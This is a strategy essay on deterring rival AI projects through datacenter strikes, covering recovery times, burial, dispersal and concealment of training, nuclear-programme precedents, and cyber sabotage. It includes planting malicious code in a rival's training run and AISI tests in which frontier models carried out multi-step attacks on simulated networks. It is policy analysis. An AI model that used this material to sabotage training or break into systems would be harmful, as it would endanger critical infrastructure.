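The chips would be the most expensive loss. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of an AI datacenter at $50 billion or more for each gigawatt of capacity, largely because of the chips. The owner would also lose the building and its power equipment, and would have to wait for replacements because other AI companies would already be ordering everything manufacturers could produce.

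The model weights might well survive a strike. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If developers also keep recent saved versions of an unfinished training run at another site, that run would lose only the training done since the last save.

They do have to make those copies in advance. Alexander Savitsky, who runs a Russian dating app with 8,000 users, told Reuters that his company could not reach its backup after the first Yandex strike because it was also in Yandex's cloud. AWS customers who had kept data only in Bahrain lost it for good. An AI developer that expected an attack could avoid this mistake at little cost. But each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, so the developer would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of a strike.

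The effect of a strike depends heavily on whether the rival has finished training its model. Training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. If the attacker waits until training has finished, the rival may still have the system the strike was meant to prevent, and enough chips elsewhere to use it. It would run fewer copies, which could matter if the plan was to have 100,000 of them do AI research.

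Most of the know-how would survive as well. Researchers usually work outside the datacenter, and they would remember which methods worked. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo, according to Meduza. A second attempt at a training run should be cheaper, because its developers can skip the experiments that failed. In an intelligence recursion, AIs would hold much of this knowledge. Their owner could store them on the same kind of drive as any other model, but they could not use the knowledge until they had chips to run on.

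### How much time a strike would buy

A simple formula turns lost chips into lost time. Suppose that a project's computing power grows by a factor *g* every year and that a strike destroys a fraction *f* of it. The project still has 1 − *f* of what it had before. If it resumes growing at the old rate, it returns to its starting point after *t* years, where

(1 − *f*) × *g*^*t* = 1

and therefore

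*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The project also stays *t* years behind where it would otherwise have been for as long as the growth rate doesn't change.

In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, losing half of its computing power sets a project back ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years, or about 9 months. The delay would be longer if only spending grew. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, and at that rate the same loss sets the project back a year.

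Researchers also keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same chips, and bombing a datacenter does not erase them. If these make each chip three times as useful every year, the project's effective computing power grows by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year, and the delay shrinks by more than half:

| Share of computing power lost | Delay if only hardware improves | Delay if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
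|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 14 months |
| 99% | 5 years | 27 months |

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, but they suggest that a single strike would delay a rival by months or a few years. In the earlier example, Country B was six months behind Country A. A nine-month delay would put B three months ahead, while a four-month delay would leave A two months ahead. A might also bomb B's datacenters in return.

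The hardest number to know is *f*, the share a strike destroys of all the computing power the project could use, which may be much more than it was using before the strike. Suppose a strike destroys 60 of a project's 100 units of computing power. With *g* = 2.5, that delays the project by a year. But if the government then gives the project 40 units that companies were using to serve customers, the project is down only 20, and the delay falls to about 3 months. The effect of a strike also depends on how much computing power the victim has elsewhere. Amazon has 39 regions, so the loss of Bahrain barely affected its worldwide capacity, while a small company with everything in Bahrain lost all its capacity.

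Computing power may grow at a different rate after a strike than before it. A frightened government might spend whatever it took to rebuild. If its computing power then grew fivefold a year, it would recover from the loss of half in about 5 months. Sanctions or a blockade would slow growth instead, and Yandex may be an example. Centrum.cz's figures give its three supercomputers a total of 70 petaflops, of which the two at Sasovo account for about 49, or 71%. If Yandex's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, recovering from their loss would take 16 months. If sanctions held growth to 20% a year, recovery would take nearly seven years. These estimates assume that both machines are beyond repair and that Yandex has no other chips to train on, and no one has confirmed either assumption. But they suggest that an attacker who could also cut off the supply of new chips would gain far more time than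 one who could only bomb.

An intelligence recursion makes the delay even harder to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that speeds up AI development tenfold. Ten years of threefold annual improvements would then arrive in one year, and the formula would give a delay of only about 10 weeks for the loss of 90% of the chips. That is surely too short, because the AIs doing the research would need those chips themselves, so losing them would slow the recursion sharply. The size of the slowdown depends on how far AI research is limited by computing power rather than by ideas, which researchers dispute. An attacker who waited for proof of a recursion could be striking when each surviving chip was most valuable.

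So a strike can delay a project but is unlikely to end it, as with past attacks on nuclear programmes. The value of the delay depends on how governments use it. Nine months might be enough to negotiate inspections if talks had already begun. If nothing else changed, the two countries would face the same choice again nine months later, and one of them would now expect to be bombed.

### Burying a datacenter

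Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state could not realistically protect a frontier AI project from a strike. In their view, nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. They concentrate on the most obvious defence, putting the project underground.

By one estimate, an underground datacenter would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Its builders would have to remove the heat of one of the world's largest supercomputers from under rock, and would find it very hard to enlarge the site later if the project needed ten times as many chips. Burial would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

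The paper gives no source for these multiples, but the delay would be serious even if the claim about time is only roughly right. If an ordinary datacenter takes two years to build, a buried one would take at least six. If leading projects' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 39 times as large by the end of those four extra years. The buried datacenter would not be quite that far behind, because its owner could still fill it with the latest chips, but its floor space and power supply would have been planned six years earlier.

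The argument that burying datacenters would cost too much has held up less well. "Several hundreds of billions" was meant to sound prohibitive in 2025, but developers now plan to spend that much on ordinary buildings. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first part, and at $50 billion a gigawatt it would cost $250 billion. A government that believed its survival was at stake might well pay twice as much to have its datacenters buried.

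Six people told Reuters that UAE officials are revising the plan for an AI datacenter campus because of the Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. They may build some of the datacenters underground, put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains, and use blast-resistant concrete. None of this is final, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned.

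Companies and governments have put small datacenters in old mines and Cold War bunkers, but a large AI campus would be harder to bury. The original design for the UAE campus covered 26 square kilometres, and nobody appears to be proposing to put all of that underground. The UAE also mostly needs protection from Iranian drones and missiles, and a bunker that stopped those might not survive a determined attack by the United States or China.

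### Spreading out, and hiding

The UAE may break up the campus instead of burying it. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters expect a network of datacenters across the country in place of the single site. If a project divides its chips equally among ten sites and loses one, *f* is 0.1 and the delay is about six weeks. An attacker would have to hit nine sites to destroy 90% of the chips. On MAIM's escalation ladder, that is a step above a strike on one datacenter and much closer to general war.

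Spreading datacenters out protects them better against accidents than against enemies. AWS's zones are meant to fail one at a time, which is reasonable to expect with fires and floods, but Iran hit two of them on the same day. Yandex had datacenters in different regions of Russia, and Ukraine attacked three within four days. An analyst at T-Investments told Reuters that Yandex could shift work to its remaining sites but would lose that option if the attacks continued. Dispersal helps most against an attacker who has few missiles or is afraid to use many.

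Some kinds of computing are easier to spread across many sites. A company can answer customers' questions with a finished model from any number of buildings, because each question can be handled separately. Training is harder to spread out, because long distances slow the exchange of results between chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* could therefore assume that a few strikes would be enough.

That assumption was already weakening when they published. Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its Gemini model on chips in several datacenters. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before comparing results. In their tests, it matched ordinary training while exchanging about 500 times less data. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with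 10 billion weights on machines on three continents.

The DiLoCo and Prime Intellect models were small by the standards of their day, and Google had excellent private connections between its sites, so these examples don't prove that a developer could spread a frontier run across dozens of places without losing efficiency. But a government that feared a strike wouldn't need perfect efficiency. If training across ten sites wasted a fifth of its computing power, it would fall about three months behind, by the same formula as before. It might gladly accept that delay to avoid losing 90% of its computing power in one night.

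Hendrycks and colleagues think a project could not hide an undeclared datacenter because satellites would easily find it. The Iranian video supports this view for large sites. It included a map of where Stargate UAE is being built, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public at the time, and two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct.

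Smaller sites are harder to identify because satellites cannot show what runs inside them, and companies such as Amazon do not usually disclose how many datacenters they have. A project spread across thirty ordinary-looking buildings could leave them in plain view and hide only what they were used for. An attacker would be unable to estimate *f*, and might bomb a building that stored bank records while the training continued elsewhere. Someone inside the project could still expose it.

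### Shooting down the attackers

Most datacenters have fences, guards and cameras to stop intruders, but these are useless against a missile. After the March attacks, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that sites in the Middle East might need missile defence. Three sources told Reuters that the UAE is now including interceptors and electronic jamming equipment in its new plans.

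No air defence stops everything. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and some got through to Amazon. Consider a defence that stops each incoming drone with 95% probability, independently of the others. It has only a 36% chance of stopping all of a group of twenty:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Air defence works better when computing capacity is spread across several sites, because the loss of one is then bearable. A defence that fails to protect one target in twenty would be good enough for an army's trucks, but not for a single $50 billion building.

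Air defences can also change what kind of attack a rival chooses. If a few missiles would not get through, the attacker has to send many, perhaps after attacking the defences first. That could dissuade a government that wanted a quick, limited operation. If it went ahead anyway, the larger attack would look much more like the start of a war.

In the MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues also want large AI datacenters in remote places, so that an attack does not endanger a city, but the best air defences are often around capitals. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, cited by Centrum.cz, considers two of Russia's largest supercomputers relatively safe because Moscow's air defences cover them. An owner who feels threatened therefore has a reason to move datacenters closer to a city, where a strike would kill more people.

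### Agreeing to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to leave these projects undefended. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It limited each country to two small missile-defence sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced that to one. The reasoning was that both countries were safer if neither could protect itself. A country with good defences might be tempted to attack first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles the other side had left. Its rival would respond by building more missiles, or by attacking before the defences were ready.

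Applied to AI, the argument is that a fortified datacenter would let its owner race for superintelligence without fear of sabotage. A rival that saw excavation begin might well strike early, in the few years when a strike could still succeed. The authors accept that even rumours of fortification could cause such alarm, so they propose formal understandings that neither side will fortify its datacenters.

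A treaty against hardening datacenters could make sense even if hardening is impractical now. Missile defences worked badly in 1972, but the United States and the Soviet Union still feared what the other's might become. Each had little to lose by giving up its own, which helped make a treaty possible. A ban on fortified datacenters would likewise be easiest to agree before anyone has built one. The UAE's plans suggest that this period may be short.

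The comparison has weaknesses. The ABM Treaty left each side able to retaliate with thousands of warheads, whereas a state that agreed to leave its datacenters open to attack would be relying on its rival's restraint. Mazarr makes a similar complaint, that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. The state could still threaten to respond to a strike with nuclear weapons or in some other way, but those threats would then protect its AI project, and the vulnerability of its datacenters would no longer deter it from racing.

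Datacenter owners also have many reasons to protect a building, whereas missile defences had only one purpose. After March 2026, anyone building in the Gulf would be negligent to ignore drones. An agreement could try to permit defences against drones but forbid deep burial, on the theory that only a great power's missiles make burial necessary. But the UAE wants some of both, and its campus would run American chips for American companies. China would have to decide whether a bunker there was meant to protect against an Iranian attack or a Chinese one.

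The ABM Treaty ended in a similar way when the United States withdrew in 2002, saying it needed defences against missiles from smaller hostile states and terrorists. Russia lost the treaty's protection even though it was not the stated reason for the withdrawal. An American or Chinese government that wanted to harden its datacenters could cite the attacks on Amazon and Yandex.

Dispersal may be the most serious problem. Satellites could check compliance with the ABM Treaty fairly well, because missile defence required huge radars that took years to build. Satellites could probably also spot the excavation for a buried supercomputer. But cloud companies already spread out their datacenters for ordinary commercial reasons, and no treaty is going to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee a time, in the "far future", when AI development needs less centralisation, and suggest that AI systems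 could inspect facilities without revealing their secrets. If developers can already train across several sites, a ban on bunkers would not cover dispersal, the easier way to survive a strike, and inspectors would need access to the computing itself.

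## What do past attacks on nuclear programmes show?

No government has openly attacked a rival's datacenters to stop it from building advanced AI, so supporters and critics of MAIM both argue from attacks on nuclear programmes. Like a frontier AI project, a nuclear programme is expensive and depends on a few large sites, and rivals fear what it may produce later. To make a bomb, a state needs either several kilograms of plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Most states that enrich uranium now use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the useful form of the metal from the rest.

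There are few cases to learn from. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on nuclear sites as relatively rare. The Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* counts only three such narrow attacks up to then: the sabotage of a plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, and Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria.

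### Iraq's reactor at Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq, before it started running. The attack took less than two minutes. Israel believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium, and covert action had failed to stop him. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French factory in 1979 and may have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq.

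France declined to rebuild the reactor, so Iraq never got it back. It is harder to say how much this delayed an Iraqi bomb, because that depends on what Iraq could have done with the reactor. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had cost Iraq as much as 15 years. Reiter, a political scientist, thinks it cost Iraq very little. He collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made, which include 1 kg a year from the CIA and 8 kg from Israel. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg, so the first bomb's worth would have taken

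5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.6 years on Israel's estimate, or 5 ÷ 1 = 5 years on the CIA's.

Both figures assume that nobody interfered. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians were working there. France could also have cut off the fuel.

After the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could confirm that the reactor was in ruins. Meanwhile its scientists worked on enriching uranium at sites the inspectors did not know about. By August 1990 they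 had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Scholars disagree about what the Osirak raid achieved. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Reiter discusses a defence of the raid by Jeremy Tamsett, who gives more weight to the slower route and points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists had not finished designing a weapon by then, so plutonium alone would not have given them one. He also reports that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, before the raid, which conflicts with Braut-Hegghammer's account. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose honesty other Iraqi insiders have questioned.

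The raid may not have caused the programme's growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and had other reasons to want a bomb. But Barak's figure of 15 years is hard to defend if Iraq was only a few years from a bomb by 1990. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* treats the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. Israel avoided the worst of this largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war and inspections that followed ended his programme.

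### Syria's reactor, and the malware at Natanz

Israel had more success in Syria. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. American intelligence officials said North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor there to make plutonium, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site before inspectors arrived, and did not retaliate. There is no public evidence that it built another.

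Syria had a single reactor and depended on foreign help, so it would have struggled to start again. The Belfer Center brief suggests that states with small programmes may give up after an attack because rebuilding looks too difficult and expensive. Secrecy probably also helped prevent retaliation. Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018, and Syria could not easily call for revenge while denying that it had a reactor. A government would find it much harder to hide the loss of a famous company's largest datacenter.

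Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until some broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, but some experts were sceptical because Iranian enrichment had recovered. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges.

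Stuxnet is good evidence for one part of the MAIM argument, that covert sabotage can do real damage without starting a war. The delay it caused may also have helped diplomats reach the 2015 agreement in which Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and accepted closer inspection. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. Fifteen years after researchers discovered Stuxnet, Israel and the United States bombed the plant it had infected.

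### Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June with attacks on three nuclear sites. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026) says that the 12-day campaign is believed to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. President Trump said that the sites had been obliterated, but a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

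Iran's uranium seems to have survived better than its centrifuges. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency thinks most of it is intact, with a significant amount in tunnels at Isfahan. Like the saved weights of a partly trained AI model, the uranium takes up little space and preserves most of the work done.

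The attacks also made the programme much harder to monitor. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). They left because of the war, and Iran then suspended cooperation. It later let them into some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. In November 2025, the agency said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium, meaning that it could not account for what had happened to it since the last inspections (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, 2025).

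On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and prevented the visit. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, and again attacked nuclear sites. Trump has repeatedly said the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb. If so, he did not think the earlier strikes had solved the problem. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20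 years. In its November report, the agency does not accuse Iran of diverting uranium to a weapon but says it cannot rule this out. Iran refuses to discuss renewed inspections while Trump is threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Inspectors therefore cannot measure what either campaign achieved, and Iran would find it easier than before to build a bomb in secret.

### Strikes that governments decided against

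Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two cases in which nobody attacked, as evidence that fear of a rising rival can make people consider extreme measures. In one, they say, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Russell usually argued instead that Washington should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and be prepared to carry out the threat. Scholars still dispute how far he went, and Russell denied having favoured preventive war but later admitted it.

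Russell was a private citizen, and the American government rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy in 1950, called it doubtful that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union surrender. It warned that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia afterwards, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. The American monopoly had already ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

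The United States came closer to attacking China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China intolerable and wanted options for preventing it. In 1963 his administration discussed commando raids with Taiwan, asked the Soviet Union about joint action, and had the military plan an air attack. The attack would have required so many bombing sorties that the Joint Chiefs of Staff also suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested and told the American envoy that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

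In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, set out the case against a strike on China's nuclear sites. The United States might not have found all the important ones. If it destroyed those it knew about, it would gain perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Johnson had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power, because American nuclear forces were so much stronger. He did not think the threat justified these risks.

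On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. The National Security Archive calls this decision provisional, and the advisers left open an attack if the two countries were already fighting. Johnson also faced an election that November and was anxious to avoid a war with China.

China tested its first bomb a month later. In August American analysts had predicted no test before 1965, but by late September they had concluded that the test site was ready, and the State Department said publicly that a test might come soon. The analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium from a suspected reactor at Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. They had thought that plant was behind schedule, but it had been producing suitable uranium since January. If American bombers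 had hit only Baotou, they would have missed the plant that made the uranium for the first bomb. Burr and Richelson believe an attack would have done far more harm than good, since Kennedy's fear that China would go on to attack its neighbours did not come true.

### From reactors to datacenters

In Iraq and Syria, Israel needed to destroy only one building. The United States and China each have many large datacenters, and their developers can move some work from one to another. Satellites can find most of these datacenters, but an attacker could still misjudge which ones mattered, as American analysts did with Lanzhou. In this respect, an attack on either country's AI would be more like the proposed 1964 attack on China than the raid on Syria.

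Rebuilding would probably be faster too. The Belfer Center brief hypothesizes that strikes work best against states just starting a nuclear programme, because a state that already knows how to make its own nuclear fuel can replace its losses more quickly, and its leaders have more reason to want a bomb after an attack. If the same is true of AI, the United States and China would be among the worst targets for a strike, since both have mature AI industries. The earlier estimate that a strike on datacenters would delay a rival by months or a few years is in the same range as the official estimates for Iran. Iraq lost its route to plutonium partly because no supplier replaced its reactor. Sanctions could similarly keep a country from replacing its chips.

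None of these strikes erased the knowledge behind the programme. Iraqi scientists moved from plutonium to uranium. Iran's Isfahan site alone employed thousands of nuclear scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, presumably because it knew bombing buildings would not be enough. The knowledge needed for AI would be even harder to suppress, because developers around the world already share many of the methods.

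The most important difference is how the target could respond. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. Iraq was already fighting Iran, and Syria kept quiet. Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar in 2025, and in 2026 it attacked targets across the Gulf, including Amazon's datacenters. The United States and China could do far more damage to each other. China did not yet have a bomb when the United States decided against attacking it in September 1964, but American officials still worried about what it might do to Taiwan in response.

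A strike between nuclear powers has one partial precedent. In August 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear programme during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border. It never attacked, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it intended to.

A supporter of MAIM could reply that superintelligence would raise the stakes. Lyndon Johnson could tolerate a Chinese bomb because the United States would remain far stronger. A president who believed that Chinese AI was about to make American nuclear weapons useless could not count on that. This is a reasonable objection to treating the China case as proof that nuclear powers will always hold back. But it depends on the president believing such a forecast, and Kennedy's forecast about China turned out to be wrong.

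In September 2025, between the two wars, Hendrycks and Khoja called MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison supports their claim that governments will attack a programme they fear before it has produced a weapon. Governments also tried several steps of an escalation ladder against Iran, from malware to bombing. But the lower steps did not make the higher ones unnecessary, which is what MAIM's proponents hope they would do.

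Iran is weaker evidence that the threat of attack deters. Its leaders knew that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and they still built up a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. The threat may have helped persuade them to stop short of building a bomb, but Iran was attacked anyway. Iran also had no comparable ability to destroy the American or Israeli nuclear programmes, whereas MAIM assumes that each side can sabotage the other.

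The Belfer Center brief notes that states have attacked enemies they suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, rather than enemies on the verge of getting them. But Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed red line, an intelligence recursion, would come late in an AI project. A government that followed the nuclear pattern might attack much earlier, on weaker evidence, while the target was still easy to hit.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards transparency and verification. Iran's case offers some support for this, because it accepted closer inspections in 2015 after years of sanctions and threats of force. But once Israel and the United States carried out the threat, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites and still had not let them back in 17 months later.

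## Why do some strategists say strikes are unnecessary?

A government worried about a rival's AI might not need to strike its datacenters. It might then avoid what happened after the bombing of Iran, when inspectors lost their access and the attackers knew less about the nuclear programme they feared. Quieter sabotage could be enough to stop the project, or the two governments could agree on limits that each can check. The rival's lead might not let it dominate anyone, or the trailing state might copy or steal whatever the leader builds. Some of these arguments conflict. For example, security good enough to prevent theft also makes quiet sabotage harder.

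### Cyberattacks instead of missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that better cyberattacks would give governments an option between firing a missile and doing nothing. A cyberattack is easier to undo than a strike, and the victim's government may be able to keep quiet about it, which gives both sides a chance to settle the matter in private.

Sabotage could work even if it damaged nothing. In one of Delaney's examples, China hides malicious code in an American training run, or just claims to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the finished model for sensitive military work, and it would struggle to dominate China with a system its own commanders did not trust. A bluff would take little effort, but it would become less convincing if American engineers kept searching and found nothing.

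China may also have better access to American datacenters than most saboteurs would. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the American AI supply chain is highly exposed to spying and disruption, partly because datacenters depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components.

Cyberattacks have so far achieved less than these possibilities suggest. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers hacking the field where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But it notes that cyberattacks have never disabled an adversary's whole society, even in the war in Ukraine. Stopping an AI project would take much less than that, but the attack would still have to do serious damage to one chosen target. *Against racing to AGI* cites evidence that this is difficult even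 for states with strong cyber forces, which in recent wars have mostly done smaller and less focused damage.

Even a successful cyberattack might not be safe for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese planners could not rule out such a response if they wrecked America's most important AI project.

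AI may be making cyberattacks more powerful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The faster rate means 5.9-fold growth in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

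AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself after gaining initial access. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before. This result is more relevant to datacenters because industrial control systems run physical equipment, such as pumps and power supplies.

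These simulated networks were easy targets. AISI notes that they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a system as well defended as a leading AI project's ought to be. The evidence on defence has a similar gap. The British government has begun trying out frontier models to protect its own networks, and *When AI leaves the lab*, its account of that work, warns that tests in artificial settings reveal only a little about real use.

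The trend probably helps the leader of an AI race more than its pursuers. A state that is behind would often have to attack with older models than the ones its target uses for defence. It might use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that these trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the length of those tasks doubles every 4.7 months, the defender's models could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the attacker's:

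2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

Skilled human hackers and disloyal employees could make up for some of this. But the trailing state, which has the most reason to consider a missile strike, is also the one whose cyberattacks are most likely to fail.

This is close to the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about in *Against racing to AGI*, in which missiles are the only deterrent left. They describe how a project with thousands of capable AIs could use many of them to find and fix flaws in its own software. AI could also help the project watch its staff and buildings much more closely, making it harder for spies to get in. The danger could arise even if only some rivals lost their other options. If China could still hack an American project but Russia could not, Russia might see a missile as its only choice.

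Delaney writes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what they are doing and stop it without bombs. But Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence, to keep them from terrorists. Developers can do both only if their security keeps out criminals and terrorists but not a great power's best hackers. Security is at that level today mostly because good security is difficult, and no company is likely to keep it there on purpose. A few years of AI-assisted bug fixing could shut out even the best hackers.

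### Would a lead be decisive?

A government would have less reason to attack a rival's datacenters, whether with missiles or malware, if the rival's lead in AI could not disempower it. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically translate into power. His CNAS study describes five ways it could shift the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, control over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and the political effects of these changes. He thinks each has limits. An AGI might design a better interceptor in a week, but people would still have to build the factory, test the weapon and train crews to use it. Stokes expects some attempts to turn AGI into power to fail. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, likewise expects AGI to add to existing forms of power, as earlier non-weapon technologies have.

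Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for a would-be monopolist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent AIs could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. An analysis in the legal and security publication Lawfare treats this as a serious but uncertain possibility, because nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. Delaney is more doubtful, since states can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks. He expects that an attack with miniature drones would still leave dozens of warheads. China has roughly 600 warheads, so an attack that disabled 95% of them would leave 30. The attacker would have to disable more than 99.8% to expect fewer than one to survive.

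Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win any conflict but might suffer heavy losses, while a state with an overwhelming advantage would win with almost none. A United States with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a war would interrupt its own enormous economic growth and might destroy a few American cities. This only partly answers China's fear, because China would have to stake its survival on the United States reasoning this way.

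Frelinger and Mueller of RAND base a policy they call AGI Rideout on these doubts. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A government that trusted such preparations could let a rival reach AGI first without striking its datacenters. But the preparations would take years, and a rival that moved from AGI to superintelligence in a few months might get there before they were finished.

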